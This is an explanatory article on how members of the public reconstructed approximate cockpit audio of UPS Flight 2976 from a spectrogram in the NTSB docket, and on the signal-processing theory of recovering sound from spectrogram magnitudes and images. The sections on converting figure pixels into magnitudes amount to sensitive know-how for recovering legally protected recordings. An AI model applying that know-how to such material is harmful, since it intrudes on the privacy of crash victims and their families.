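# How cockpit audio from UPS Flight 2976 was reconstructed from a published spectrogram

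## The crash, the published files and the events of May 2026

UPS Flight 2976 was a cargo flight that crashed on takeoff from Louisville, Kentucky, on 4 November 2025. In May 2026 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates civil aviation accidents, published a spectrogram (a picture of sound) of the airplane's cockpit voice recording. US law forbids the agency from releasing the recording itself. Within about two days, members of the public had computed approximate audio from the picture and posted it online, and the NTSB had taken its whole public archive of investigation files offline. Such audio is a reconstruction, a new sound file that approximates the recording but is not a copy of it.

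### The crash

The airplane was a McDonnell Douglas MD-11F, the freighter version of a three-engine widebody jet, bound for Honolulu with a crew of three. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, the takeoff was uneventful until the airplane raised its nose to leave the runway. The left engine then broke away from the wing together with its pylon, the structure that attaches it to the wing. The engine caught fire as it passed over the fuselage, and a second fire burned on the wing near where the pylon had been. The airplane reached only about 30 feet by its radio altimeter, struck the roof of a UPS warehouse with its left landing gear and came down in a storage yard and two buildings beyond. Investigators found fatigue cracks, which grow in metal under repeated loading, in the broken pylon mount. The preliminary report lists the deaths of the three crew members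 and eleven people on the ground. The agency's chair, Jennifer Homendy (2026), gave the number on the ground as twelve in *Opening Remarks at the NTSB Investigative Hearing on UPS Flight 2976*, because one more person had died 51 days after the accident. Another 23 people on the ground were physically injured.

### The recorder, the transcript and the docket

A cockpit voice recorder (CVR) is a protected device that records speech and all other sound in an aircraft's cockpit. The NTSB's *Recommendations Spotlight Archive* explains that these recordings help investigators understand a crew's decisions, workload and coordination, which other sources often cannot show. Most recorders overwrite everything but the last two hours. Flight 2976's recorder survived the fire with about 2 hours and 4 minutes of audio, including the entire accident flight. The NTSB took it to its laboratory in Washington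 and convened a CVR group, with members from the parties to the investigation, to transcribe the flight.

The group produces a transcript of what the crew said and of other sounds on the recording. The agency publishes the transcript but withholds the audio. Its staff listen to recordings in soundproofed rooms at headquarters, and the agency showed one of these rooms to reporters in January 2026. NTSB engineer Chris Babcock told them that the work happens there because the agency protects the audio, according to *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private*, an NPR story from Michigan Public.

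A docket is the NTSB's public file of evidence for one investigation. Under federal regulations, it contains the investigators' factual reports and any other documents and exhibits the agency considers pertinent (reproduced in CustomsMobile, 2026). Anyone may access it, and the agency must add material as it becomes available (CustomsMobile, 2026). Exhibits from any hearing also go into the docket. A large body of evidence can therefore become public long before investigators settle on a cause, as happened here. The NTSB (2026) announced on 12 May that it would open a docket for the crash, under investigation number DCA26MA024, at the start of its two-day hearing.

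The first day of the hearing covered maintenance reporting and how Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration handle known safety problems, and the second covered the design of engine pylons. Cockpit sound was not on the agenda, but the docket was much broader. In the CNN story *A PDF let the internet hear the final words in the cockpit*, Skores lists thousands of pages of reports in the docket, along with video of the engine coming off, the CVR transcript, and a PDF with an analysis of a spectrogram of the recorded audio.

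In a spectrogram, time runs along one axis and frequency along the other, and colour or brightness shows how strong each frequency is at each moment. Unlike a transcript, which records the words but not the voices, a spectrogram preserves much of the sound, though an untrained reader could not make out any words in it.

### Why investigators made the picture

Investigators were trying to identify what they described on the recording as a "high pitch ringing sound" that began just after the airplane rotated. Michigan Public reports that they could not work out what it was.

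In a cockpit emergency, alarms, engine noise and talk overlap, and they are hard to separate by ear. On a spectrogram, a steady tone appears as a horizontal line. An investigator can measure the line's height and look for a known source that produces a line at the same height. Paddle Your Own Kanoo's *Federal Crash Investigators Discover Internet Sleuths Have Attempted to Reconstruct Cockpit Voice* (2026) lists engine sounds, warning tones, mechanical signatures and impacts as the usual targets. An NTSB report that analyses recorded sounds in this way is called a sound spectrum study.

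To find the source of the ringing in the Flight 2976 recording, engineers recorded various cockpit sounds in another MD-11 and compared their spectrograms with the one from the accident. Jalopnik's *Crashed UPS Plane's Flight Crew's Final Words Extracted From A PDF* describes this test, summarising a video by the YouTuber Scott Manley. AVweb's *NTSB Friday Updates on UPS MD-11 Crash* reported that UPS had agreed in the week of the crash to supply an MD-11 of the same configuration for comparative inspection, but it is unclear whether the sound test used that airplane. The test did not identify the source of the ringing, which was still unknown at the end of May 2026.

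More exact figures for the ringing come second-hand, from a commenter in an online forum who quoted the NTSB as placing it primarily at about 6.35 kHz (6,350 cycles per second), starting at 17:13:05.5 local time and continuing with varying strength to the end of the recording. The quoted passage also includes a second tone at about 2.1 kHz, also unidentified. The wording reads like an NTSB report, and the start time agrees with press accounts, but the figures are less reliable than the rest until someone checks them against the study.

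If they are right, the ringing started five or six seconds before the first abnormal engine reading, since the NTSB said in a January 2026 update that the recorded engine data had been normal until 17:13:11. That would explain why investigators wanted to know what made the noise. The flight data stop at about 17:13:30, so the ringing would have lasted for roughly the last 25 seconds of the flight, and a plot of all of it has to cover the crew's final half-minute. A plot that shows tones at both 2.1 and 6.35 kHz also takes in much of the range that makes speech intelligible, most of which lies below about 4 kHz, so it could include the pilots' voices without anyone intending it to.

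In the days after the crash, the NTSB also mentioned a persistent bell on the recording, but none of the accounts of the unexplained ringing connect it with that bell.

### From the hearing to the closure of the dockets

The docket opened to the public on the morning of Tuesday 19 May 2026, the first day of the hearing. In *Feds unwittingly leak pilots' pre-crash conversation*, an article for the technology news site The Register, Claburn (2026) gives the same date for the spectrogram's release.

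Manley, an engineer and pilot who makes popular videos about space, science and aviation, noticed the spectrogram by the next day. In a post on X on 20 May, quoted by Claburn, he noted that the NTSB does not release cockpit recordings but had released an image of a spectrogram in this case. He doubted that this was a good idea, since "you can probably reconstruct a lot of audio" from the data in the image. Manley later paraphrased the post more bluntly in his video, recalling that he had written that he thought the agency had accidentally released cockpit audio.

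The post's role in what followed is not quite settled. Jalopnik leaves open whether it gave people the idea or they had it independently, and adds that Manley has since deleted the post. Michigan Public reports that some of his followers took it as a challenge, and interviewed one man who had produced his own audio after the post but did not put it online. The post therefore prompted at least some of the attempts, but people might have tried without it, since the file was public and the underlying method was decades old.

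The hearing ended that same Wednesday. In closing remarks published by the NTSB (2026), the chair said that the hearing transcript and all materials entered into the record would become part of the public docket. By the following afternoon, the docket was no longer publicly available.

In the meantime, clips had appeared on X and Reddit. Skores describes one that covered the last 30 seconds of the flight, with background noise and echoes. It also included recordings from the NTSB's test on the other aircraft, presumably because those spectrograms were in the same PDF. Part of the audio that circulated as the sound of Flight 2976 therefore came from a different airplane that was not in distress.

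The agency responded publicly at 3:07 p.m. Eastern time on Thursday 21 May, in a post on X (NTSB, 2026). The same text appeared on the NTSB's *Docket Status* web page, which visitors saw in place of the files. The agency acknowledged that people had reconstructed "approximations of cockpit voice recorder audio" from its sound spectrum imagery, and attributed this to advances in image recognition and computational methods. It repeated that federal law prohibits the release of cockpit audio, and said the docket system was temporarily unavailable while staff examined the scope of the issue. Manley replied to the post, thanking the agency for looking into it.

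Homendy also wrote on X that day. She found it "deeply troubling" that technology could extract cockpit audio from data the agency shares to help the public understand an accident. She called the posts "disgusting" and "manipulated", and urged X, Reddit and other platforms to take them down. Claburn could still find reconstructions on X on the evening of 22 May, Eastern time.

The closure covered the files of thousands of investigations, and Michigan Public calls it unprecedented. An agency spokesperson told Skores that the NTSB had been publishing this type of material for years and "nobody was aware that you can recreate audio from a picture", so staff now had to make sure that nothing else in the dockets could compromise anyone's privacy. Engineers had known how to do it since at least the 1980s, but the remark is probably true of the agency's own staff, and it explains the scale of the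 response. If staff had never treated spectrograms as sensitive, they had no reason to keep track of which dockets contained one, and any older file might have one.

The NTSB reopened most of its dockets on 22 May but kept 42 closed. By 30 May it had also restored the docket for Flight 2976, and its spokesman, Peter Knudson, told NPR that 41 others remained under review. He said the agency was evaluating additional safeguards but did not describe them.

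By then Manley regretted his part. In the interview reported by Michigan Public, he maintained that the NTSB should not have published the images, but said it was his mistake to "idly speculate in public on something that could have serious legal consequences". He said that if he had thought about it properly, he would have worked on the question a bit more himself or simply notified the NTSB.

It is unclear whether the restored docket still contains the spectrogram. Knudson's published remarks do not cover this. Staff may have removed the picture or replaced it with a version less useful for recovering speech, but both possibilities are guesses. The outcome for the 41 dockets is also uncertain. The agency's main page on the accident, the NTSB's *UPS Flight 2976 Crash During Takeoff* (2026), does not resolve either question because it was last updated on 14 January 2026, four months before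 these events. It lists a preliminary report and a January update, but no final report.

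## What a spectrogram records and what it leaves out

A spectrogram is made with the short-time Fourier transform (STFT), which cuts sound into short overlapping frames and measures the frequencies in each one. Each measurement has a magnitude and a phase, but a spectrogram shows only the magnitude, so it can't be played directly. Less information is lost than this suggests, because overlapping frames measure the same stretch of sound several times.

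### The short-time Fourier transform

Digital audio is a list of numbers called samples, each giving the air pressure at one instant relative to its resting level. The sample rate is the number of samples per second, and a recording can hold frequencies up to half that rate. At 16,000 samples per second, the limit is 8,000 Hz.

To compute an STFT, a program takes a run of consecutive samples (the frame) and multiplies it by a window, a curve that usually fades the frame in and out so that the abrupt cut does not add frequencies of its own. The program measures a fixed set of frequencies in the result, moves along by a number of samples called the hop, and repeats. If the hop is shorter than the frame, neighbouring frames overlap. In symbols:

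$$X(r,k)=\sum_{n=0}^{W-1} x[rL+n]\,w[n]\,e^{-2\pi i kn/W}$$

Here x is the signal, w the window, W the frame length in samples, L the hop, r the frame number and k the number of the frequency bin. The bins are the evenly spaced frequencies the program measures, and bin k represents a wave that completes k cycles in one frame. With 512-sample frames at 16,000 samples a second, the bins are 31.25 Hz apart, and a steady 1,000 Hz tone falls in bin 32.

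The exponential in the formula is shorthand for a cosine wave and a sine wave. Each entry of the STFT is therefore a complex number, a + bi, where a measures how well the frame matches the cosine and b measures how well it matches the sine. The magnitude, √(a² + b²), is the strength of the entry's frequency in that frame. The phase is an angle that gives the wave's position in its cycle when the frame begins. If the 1,000 Hz tone starts a quarter of a cycle later, the magnitude in bin 32 stays the same and the phase changes by 90 degrees.

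Spectrograms usually show magnitudes in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which a tenfold increase adds 20. This makes quiet sounds visible next to loud ones, and the conversion itself loses no information because anyone who knows the scale can reverse it. The method described in Aalto University's textbook page *The Griffin-Lim algorithm* can therefore recover sound from magnitude, power (magnitude squared) or log-power spectrograms.

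### Fine timing or fine frequency

Longer frames distinguish closer frequencies but blur the timing of short sounds. A 512-sample frame lasts 32 milliseconds, and its frequency bins are too far apart to separate two steady tones at 1,000 and 1,020 Hz. A 2,048-sample frame has bins about 8 Hz apart and separates the tones, but it lasts 128 milliseconds, so anything shorter smears out in time. A 64-sample frame lasts 4 milliseconds and would show two clicks 10 milliseconds apart as two events, but its bins are 250 Hz apart.

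Capturing two clicks in one frame mostly makes the picture harder to read. Clicks 10 milliseconds apart in a 512-sample frame leave a ripple across the frequencies, with peaks 100 Hz apart. The ripple preserves their spacing, although a viewer would not see two clicks.

An investigator looking for a steady ringing tone can use long frames, but speech requires shorter ones. In the 1982 MIT doctoral thesis *Signal Estimation from Short-time Spectral Magnitude*, Nawab notes that engineers generally treat the character of speech as constant over only about 20 milliseconds.

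### Two samples, then three

The effect of dropping the phase is easiest to see with frames of two samples, a and b, and a flat window that leaves them unchanged. Each frame then has two bins. Bin 0 contains the sum, a + b, and bin 1 contains the difference, a − b.

The entries are 3 and −1 for the signal (1, 2), and 3 and 1 for (2, 1). The magnitudes are 3 and 1 in both cases, and only the phase of bin 1 differs, at 180 degrees for −1 and 0 degrees for 1. Nobody can therefore tell the two signals apart using only the magnitudes of this one frame. Measuring more frequencies would not help, because the second signal is the first one backwards and, as Nawab points out, reversing a signal in time never changes its spectral magnitudes.

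Now add a third sample, 0, to each signal, and a second frame that overlaps the first by one sample.

| Signal | Magnitudes, samples 1 and 2 | Magnitudes, samples 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 0) | 3 and 1 | 2 and 2 |
| (2, 1, 0) | 3 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

The second frame shares a sample with the first, and this overlap settles what the missing phase left open, apart from the overall sign. The second frame's magnitudes are 2 and 2, so one of its samples must be 0 and the other 2 or −2. The first frame allows the shared sample to be only 1, 2, −1 or −2, so it must be 2 or −2. The sample before it must then be 1 or −1, with the same sign.

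The signal (−1, −2, 0) still gives the same magnitudes as (1, 2, 0), however much the windows overlap. Reversing every sign doesn't change how the audio sounds. It only turns each rise in air pressure into an equal fall, as swapping the two wires of a loudspeaker does.

Without overlap, each two-sample frame has four possible contents (two orders, each with two signs), as long as its samples differ in size and neither is zero. Ten such frames in a row would leave 4¹⁰ signals, more than a million, with the same spectrogram. The survey *Fourier Phase Retrieval* (2017) gives the general rule: if the hop is at least as long as the window, the magnitudes cannot determine the signal, because each frame must be solved separately.

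### Counting at a realistic scale

With the same 512-sample frame at 16,000 samples a second and a hop of 128 samples, there are 125 frames a second. The formula gives 512 bins per frame, but audio samples are real numbers, so the upper half mirrors the lower half and programs keep only 257 bins (half the frame length plus one), from 0 to 8,000 Hz. The documentation of librosa, a Python audio library, uses this convention. Each second of sound therefore produces 257 × 125 = 32,125 magnitudes, about twice the number of samples.

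The hop controls the ratio of magnitudes to unknown samples. With a hop of 512, there would be about 8,000 magnitudes for 16,000 samples, and no method could recover a general signal from them. A hop of 256 gives about as many magnitudes as samples.

Having as many magnitudes as samples is also not enough. The single two-sample frame had two magnitudes for two unknowns and still left four candidates. *On signal reconstruction without noisy phase*, a mathematical paper on the general problem, gives the critical number as 2N − 1 magnitudes for N real samples, if each measurement is a weighted sum with real weights. By that count, one second of audio would need 31,999 magnitudes, and the example has 32,125. However, an STFT's weights are complex, so the threshold is only a rough guide here.

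Recovering a signal generally requires enough magnitudes, but having enough does not prove that recovery is possible. Neighbouring frames in the example share three quarters of their samples, so the 32,125 magnitudes are far from independent. Some signals remain ambiguous even with many more magnitudes than samples. Proving that the magnitudes determine a signal requires a theorem about the STFT.

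### When magnitudes determine the signal

The classic result is by Nawab, Quatieri and Lim (1983), in *Signal reconstruction from short-time Fourier transform magnitude*. They showed that STFT magnitudes represent a signal uniquely "under mild restrictions on the signal and the analysis window". Nawab had set out such conditions in his thesis the year before. For a hop of one sample, they are:

- The window has a known, finite length W and no zeros inside it.
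- The signal has a first or a last non-zero sample, with only silence beyond it.
- No run of more than W − 2 zeros separates two non-zero samples.
- The sign of the first non-zero sample is known. Without this, the result holds up to an overall change of sign.

The proof gives a procedure for recovering the signal, shown here on (1, 2, 0) with two-sample frames. The frame starts in the silence before the signal and moves forward one sample at a time. The first frame to include sound contains (0, 1) and has magnitudes 1 and 1, so the first sample is 1 if we take the positive sign. The next frame has magnitudes 3 and 1. Since (a + b)² − (a − b)² = 4ab, the product of its two samples is (9 − 1)/4 = 2, so the second sample is 2. The next frame has magnitudes 2 and 2, so the product is 0 and the third sample is 0. Each new frame adds one unknown sample, which can be found from the frame's magnitudes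 and the samples already recovered.

The silence at one end matters because complete frames from the middle of a signal may not be enough to identify it. If a signal alternates 1, 2, 1, 2, every such frame has magnitudes 3 and 1. The same is true of 2, 1, 2, 1, so more of these frames would never distinguish the two signals.

Practical spectrograms use hops much longer than one sample, which makes the conditions harder to meet. For a hop of L samples, Nawab's result requires that L be at most half the frame length W, that gaps contain no more than W − 2L zeros, and that L consecutive samples be known in advance, starting with the first non-zero one. With 512-sample frames and a hop of 128, those known samples amount to 8 milliseconds of the original audio, which someone with only the picture doesn't have.

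He added this last condition because he had found counterexamples. A small one of the same type uses four-sample frames with a hop of two and the signals (1, 2, 3, 6) and (2, 1, 6, 3), each with silence on both sides. Three frames contain sound, and they cover the first pair of samples, all four samples and the last pair. In each frame, the two signals have equal magnitudes at every frequency, although the frames overlap by half. The first signal is the pair (1, 2) followed by three times that pair, and the second is built the same way from (2, 1). No frame edge splits a pair, so replacing (1, 2) with (2, 1) throughout changes only the phases.

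Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) used the same pair in *Algorithmic Implementation of Multi-Window STFT Phase Retrieval*, where they built a counterexample for continuous signals from smooth pulses in the proportions 1 to 2 and 2 to 1. It works for a flat window even if the frames start at several sets of evenly spaced times, each set shifted differently, and every frequency is available.

These signals are special cases. If the last sample of (1, 2, 3, 6) were 5 and the program evaluated eight frequencies per frame, only the negative of the new signal, (−1, −2, −3, −5), would have the same magnitudes. With four frequencies per frame, (2, 1, 5, 3) would have them too.

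Jaganathan, Eldar and Hassibi (2015), in *STFT Phase Retrieval*, proved a general version that requires no samples to be known in advance. If neighbouring frames overlap at all, the magnitudes determine almost every signal without zero samples, up to an overall phase. The window, of length W, must have no zeros and be at most half as long as the signal, and each frame must have magnitudes for at least 2W frequencies. The exceptions form a set of measure zero, so a signal drawn at random has zero probability of being one.

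Their argument uses the overlap between frames to narrow down the possible signals. The magnitudes of one frame leave at most 2^W possible contents, apart from an overall phase. Each possibility implies a size for a sample that the frame shares with its neighbour, and the neighbour has its own list of possible sizes. For almost every signal, the two lists have only one value in common. But uniqueness does not by itself provide a practical way to find the answer, because with 512-sample frames, 2^512 is a number with 155 digits, and no computer could check a list that long.

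The theorem does not quite cover ordinary audio either. It concerns complex-valued signals, and real-valued signals, such as audio, have measure zero among those, so in principle they could all be exceptions. The usual 512-sample frame with 512 frequencies also has only half as many frequencies as the theorem requires.

Other work makes these gaps look less serious. *Some results on the time-frequency sampling of the short-time Fourier transform magnitude* (Izraelevitz, 1985) built on the 1983 result and showed that, with a hop of L samples, almost any 2L magnitudes from each frame are enough to reconstruct the signal. The example has a hop of 128, so it needs 256 magnitudes per frame, and it has 257.

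Eldar, Sidorenko and colleagues (2014), in *Sparse Phase Retrieval from Short-Time Fourier Measurements*, proved that a spectrogram with a hop of one sample determines any signal without zero samples, up to an overall phase. Their theorem treats the signal as a loop of N samples and requires that N be at least 2W − 1, that N and W − 1 have no common factor, and that the Fourier transform of the squared window contain no zeros. Their proof fails for longer hops, so they ran simulations. Using 16-sample frames with only 16 frequencies, they recovered many 64-sample signals at hops of 2, 4 and 8. The signals were sparse, meaning each could be described with a few building blocks, and one of the methods made use of this. The results are encouraging for speech but don't show that it can be recovered at longer hops.

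Silence causes a further ambiguity. Eldar and colleagues also proved that if a gap of zeros is too long for any frame to include sound from both sides, the sign of everything after the gap can change without affecting any magnitude. In speech, this would reverse the polarity of one phrase relative to the one before, which a listener would not notice. A gap of exact zeros is also unlikely in a cockpit because the noise is continuous.

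The limits are stricter for continuous signals. Grohs and Liehr (2021), in *On foundational discretization barriers in STFT phase retrieval*, proved that no combination of window and regular measurement grid can determine every signal of finite energy, so any guarantee from such a grid must be limited to certain signals. Digital audio is already a restricted class, but the theorem is good reason to distrust any claim that a spectrogram always determines the sound.

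### The claim that a spectrogram is "the same audio"

In online discussions of Flight 2976, people often claimed that a spectrogram is literally the same audio in another form and that converting it back is trivial. Manley suggested a similar view when, in a later paraphrase of his post quoted by NPR, he called the published images "cockpit audio recordings".

The claim is true of the full STFT, with its phases. A program reverses the Fourier transform of each frame, which returns the samples of that frame multiplied by the window. If y_r[n] is the value that frame r returns for sample n, the original sample is

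$$x[n]=\frac{\sum_r w[n-rL]\,y_r[n]}{\sum_r w[n-rL]^2}$$

Eldar and colleagues give an equivalent formula, which is exact as long as every sample falls under a non-zero part of at least one window. In the 512-sample example, the full STFT contains 64,000 real numbers a second, four for each sample, which is more than reconstruction needs. Stanković's *On the STFT Inversion Redundancy* shows that full reconstruction is possible with only as many STFT coefficients as there are samples.

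The same operation fails on magnitudes alone. For the signal (1, 2), the full entries are 3 and −1. Half their sum is 1 and half their difference is 2, which recovers the signal. A spectrogram keeps only their magnitudes, 3 and 1. Half their sum is 2 and half their difference is 1, so the result is (2, 1), the wrong signal. Using the magnitudes this way sets every phase to zero. In a longer frame, that lines up the crests of all the waves at the first sample, regardless of where they were in the original sound.

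The sound can still be recoverable without the recorded phases, because phase and magnitude in a short-time Fourier transform (STFT) are related. *On Phase-Magnitude Relationships in the Short-Time Fourier Transform* (Auger, Chassande-Mottin and Flandrin, 2012) derives formulas for how each changes across time and frequency, and uses them to relate the two. With enough overlap between frames, exact magnitudes probably determine most signals except for a change of sign, which is inaudible. Someone who starts from a published spectrogram has to search for phases that make overlapping frames agree, using magnitudes read from an image, which are less exact than these results assume.

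## What is lost when a spectrogram is published as a picture

Spectrogram software produces a table of magnitudes, with a column for each frame and a row for each frequency bin. McLoughlin, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis*, describe a spectrogram as a matrix characterised by the resolution and span of its two dimensions. Someone with the table can reconstruct very good sound from it. Slaney, in *Pattern Playback from 1950 to 1995*, calls his reconstructions from spectrograms indistinguishable from the original.

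A figure in a PDF is usually a grid of coloured pixels with axes and labels around it. Plotting software makes the figure by resizing the spectrogram's table of sound levels to fit the page and replacing each level with a colour. Other software may then compress the image. Recovering the sound means reversing these steps, but several of them destroy information.

### From pixels to magnitudes

Suppose a spectrogram figure is 1,500 pixels wide and 600 high, not counting its margins. It shows 30 seconds of sound from 0 to 8,000 Hz, on a colour scale from −80 to 0 decibels. It was drawn from a table of values computed from audio at 16,000 samples a second, with 512-sample frames and a hop of 128 samples.

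The first step is to extract the image from the PDF. A PDF often stores a picture at a higher resolution than a screen shows, so a screenshot may lose detail.

The next step is to convert pixels into seconds and hertz, which requires two labelled marks on each axis. The figure has 50 columns per second, so each column covers 20 milliseconds, and each row covers 13.3 Hz. Column 700 starts at 14 seconds, and row 75, counting from the bottom, starts at 1,000 Hz. Misreading the top of the frequency axis as 10,000 Hz instead of 8,000 Hz would make every frequency a quarter too high, including the pitch of any voices. A wrong time scale would make people talk too fast or too slowly, but at the right pitch.

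Some figures have a logarithmic frequency axis, on which equal distances represent equal ratios. With 600 pixel rows between 80 and 8,000 Hz, a row near 100 Hz would cover less than 1 Hz and a row near 5,000 Hz about 38 Hz. The program has to account for these unequal widths before it can fill in evenly spaced frequency bins.

The table had 125 frames per second and the figure has 50 columns per second, so each column covers two and a half frames on average. Depending on its settings, the plotting software either blended those frames or kept one and dropped the rest. Even in the better case, where each column is a single intact frame, the frames are now 320 samples apart instead of 128, and neighbouring frames share 192 of their 512 samples, down from 384. The new spacing also exceeds half the frame length, or 256 samples, which is the limit in Nawab's conditions for recovering a signal.

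The picture in this example loses less frequency detail. The software spread 257 frequency bins over 600 rows of pixels, so a program can average the rows back into bins without losing much. But no processing of the image can recover frequencies beyond the end of the axis. An axis that stopped at 4,000 Hz would leave out most of the hiss in an "s".

The program then turns colours into levels and levels into magnitudes:

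$$D=D_{\min}+\frac{p}{255}\,(D_{\max}-D_{\min}),\qquad M=10^{D/20}$$

Here p is the position of the pixel's colour on a scale of 256 colours numbered from 0 to 255, D is the level in decibels and M is the magnitude. In the invented figure, colour 204 stands for −16 decibels, a magnitude of about 0.16. Neighbouring colours are about 0.3 decibels apart, so rounding to the nearest one changes a magnitude by less than 2 percent, which is small compared with the other errors.

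To find p, a program can match each pixel to the closest colour on the bar beside the figure. Converting the picture to grey is quicker but fails on many colour scales. A common brightness formula gives pure yellow a value of 226 out of 255 and pure red only 76, so on a scale that runs from blue through green and yellow to red, the loudest sounds would be reconstructed as quieter than moderately loud ones.

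The code in a UT Austin course solution (2025) converts an image's red, green and blue values into hue and saturation, then calculates the magnitude from the saturation and the phase from the hue. Although the image was made for the exercise and contained the phases, which a normal spectrogram does not, the solution still reports a loss of information.

If the figure has no colour bar, a person can usually guess which colours represent louder sounds, but not how many decibels the scale covers. Suppose the true range is 80 decibels and someone assumes 40. A sound 100 times as strong as the background would be reconstructed as only 10 times as strong, so the noise would be louder relative to the voices. If the range is right but the top of the scale is wrong, only the overall volume changes.

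The picture does not preserve levels beyond either end of its colour scale. A sound at −93 decibels has the same darkest colour as one at −80, so it reads back at more than four times its true magnitude. If the program treats the darkest colour as silence instead, faint consonants disappear. At the other end, an alarm at +6 decibels reads back at half its true magnitude, and any voice that overlaps it in time and frequency is lost because the colour there is already at its maximum.

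Compression can do more damage than any of this, depending on the format. PNG preserves every pixel. JPEG divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and discards the finest detail in each. In the invented figure, one block covers 160 milliseconds and 107 Hz. JPEG files also commonly store colour at half the resolution of brightness, which makes a level encoded as a hue especially vulnerable.

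Gridlines and labels hide whatever is under them. They can also add sound. If white is the loudest colour, a white horizontal line at 1,000 Hz becomes a steady whistle, and a white vertical line at every second becomes a regular click. A program can fill in a thin line using the pixels on either side. A text label 100 pixels wide and 20 high is harder to repair because it covers two seconds of sound across a band of 267 Hz.

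### Too few numbers for the waveform

Even with perfect colours and no labels, the invented figure provides 257 × 50 = 12,850 magnitudes for each second of sound, compared with 32,125 in the table and 16,000 samples in the audio. Many different waveforms would therefore give the same picture, and no method could determine from the picture alone which of them was on the recording.

The number of separate values depends on the frame length. Frames of 2,048 samples would produce 1,025 bins, more than the figure's 600 rows, so every row could carry a separate value. That would give 30,000 values per second, just under the rough threshold of 31,999 for one second of audio. But each column would then describe 128 milliseconds of sound, long enough to blur one consonant into the next.

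The words can still be understood when the exact waveform is lost. Two people can say the same sentence and produce waveforms that hardly match at any sample, and listeners understand both.

### What carries the words

The most prominent features in a spectrogram of speech are the formants. Haskins Laboratories' *Legacy*, a set of web pages on the laboratories' early speech research, defines them as the main bands of energy, which come from the resonances of the vocal tract. The bands move up and down in frequency as the tongue, jaw and lips change the tract's shape. The energy in each part of the frequency range also rises and falls with the syllables.

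To understand speech, listeners need its changes in frequency and loudness to match. *Hemispheric Asymmetries in Speech Perception* reports a test of this with sounds made of only two bands of noise-like energy. The sounds were intelligible when the frequencies and loudness of the bands followed the same sentence, but not when the frequencies came from one sentence and the loudness from another, even though those sounds were just as complex.

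The best measurements of how much detail this requires are in *The Modulation Transfer Function for Speech Intelligibility* (Elliott and Theunissen, 2009). The researchers treated the spectrogram as a pattern of ripples along the time and frequency axes. They filtered out ripples of chosen sizes, converted the result back into sound and tested how well people understood it. Comprehension suffered when they removed time ripples slower than 12 per second or frequency ripples with fewer than 4 per kilohertz. Time ripples between 1 and 7 per second mattered most.

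The invented figure is well within these limits. Fifty columns a second can show up to 25 changes per second, and 257 bins over 8 kilohertz can show up to 16 ripples per kilohertz. The figure would have to be much more cramped for resizing alone to make the words unintelligible. If the same 1,500 columns covered two and a half minutes, there would be only 10 columns a second. They could show at most 5 changes per second, which would exclude part of the most important range.

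Speech can also remain intelligible when parts of it are missing. *Three Factors Are Critical in Order to Synthesize Intelligible Noise-Vocoded Japanese Speech* reviews experiments that degraded the spectrum and concludes that spectral cues are highly redundant. "Checkerboard speech", for example, has patches removed in a chequered pattern across time and frequency. According to *Rivalry between pitch and timbre in auditory stream segregation*, listeners understood nearly all of it when the pattern had 16 or 20 frequency bands. With only two or four bands, and patches lasting 80 to 160 milliseconds, scores fell to between 35 and 40 percent. Gridlines are therefore unlikely to hide a word, but a large label over the formants could.

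These experiments used clear recordings of sentences, and the experimenters controlled how they were damaged. In a cockpit emergency, engine noise and alarms appear in the same part of the picture as the speech, so the limits are at least as severe for a noisy recording.

### What carries the speaker

Pitch is the most obvious clue to a voice. A voiced sound consists of a fundamental frequency and its multiples, the harmonics, which form horizontal stripes in a spectrogram with long enough frames. The spacing between stripes equals the fundamental frequency, so a voice at 100 Hz has 10 stripes per kilohertz and one at 200 Hz has 5. Elliott and Theunissen found that removing patterns that repeat 3 to 7 times per kilohertz made listeners misjudge the sex of female speakers more often. This range only partly overlaps the one that mattered for comprehension.

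A picture can therefore preserve the words but lose the pitch. The 512-sample frames in the invented figure are long enough to separate stripes 100 Hz apart. With 64-sample frames, the stripes would merge and the pitch would appear as vertical pulses, one every 10 milliseconds for a 100 Hz voice. If each column covered 20 milliseconds, those pulses would blur together, but the formants would remain visible.

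Recognising a person is much harder than telling a man from a woman, but removing the pitch does not make a speaker anonymous. In *Talker identification based on phonetic information*, Remez, Fellowes and Rubin (1997) replaced speech with a few pure tones that followed the formants. Listeners who knew the speakers could still recognise many of them, apparently by their pronunciation. A colleague or relative might therefore recognise a pilot from a crude reconstruction, even if a stranger could learn nothing about the voice from it.

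### Speech from paper

People turned pictures back into speech long before digital audio. One aim of a 1940s US patent, *Translation of visual symbols*, was to produce audible speech waves from a sound spectrogram. The best-known machine of this kind was the Pattern Playback, which Haskins Laboratories dates to the late 1940s and credits to Franklin S. Cooper and his colleagues.

The machine shone light through a spinning tone wheel, which made the light flicker at 50 frequencies at once, all multiples of 120 Hz, up to 6,000 Hz. The light fell on a spectrogram on a moving belt, with each frequency landing at its own height in the picture. Where the picture showed energy, light reached a photocell, which turned the flicker into an electrical signal for a loudspeaker. The belt moved at 7.2 inches per second, according to *Pattern Playback*, a page on the machine's operating principles.

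The operators had no phases from the original speech and far fewer frequencies than the 257 in the invented figure. Because the fundamental was fixed at 120 Hz, every speaker came out in the same monotone. Haskins Laboratories says the output could nevertheless be perceived as speech, and its researchers used the machine to work out which features of a spectrogram listeners rely on.

Speech can be reconstructed even from a hand-painted copy of a spectrogram. An August 1958 recording described by Haskins Laboratories contains one short phrase played first from a photographic negative of the spectrogram, then from a detailed copy in white paint on clear plastic, and finally from a simplified painted copy. Simplifying the picture by hand removes more information than most image compression does. However, a demonstration phrase is weaker evidence than a test with new sentences, because people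 can hear a phrase more easily when they know what it should be.

A later digital version, described in *Digital Pattern Playback*, works similarly. It sets every phase to zero and uses 16-millisecond frames placed 10 milliseconds apart. Zero phases put a pulse at the same place in each frame, so the pulses repeat 100 times a second and the voice has a constant pitch of 100 Hz, whatever the speaker's pitch was.

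Old printed spectrograms can also be turned back into sound. Patrick Feaster described on his site Phonozoic (2009) how he had played three speech spectrograms published in 1946 and 1947, using software that treats any image as a spectrogram. All three were black on white, so he inverted them first. One stopped at 3,500 Hz and another at 4,000 Hz. The book's caption for the third gave the phrase "she was waiting on my lawn", but Feaster heard "at" instead of "on". He also knew that the version with "at" was a standard telephone test phrase, which supports his correction but may have influenced what he heard.

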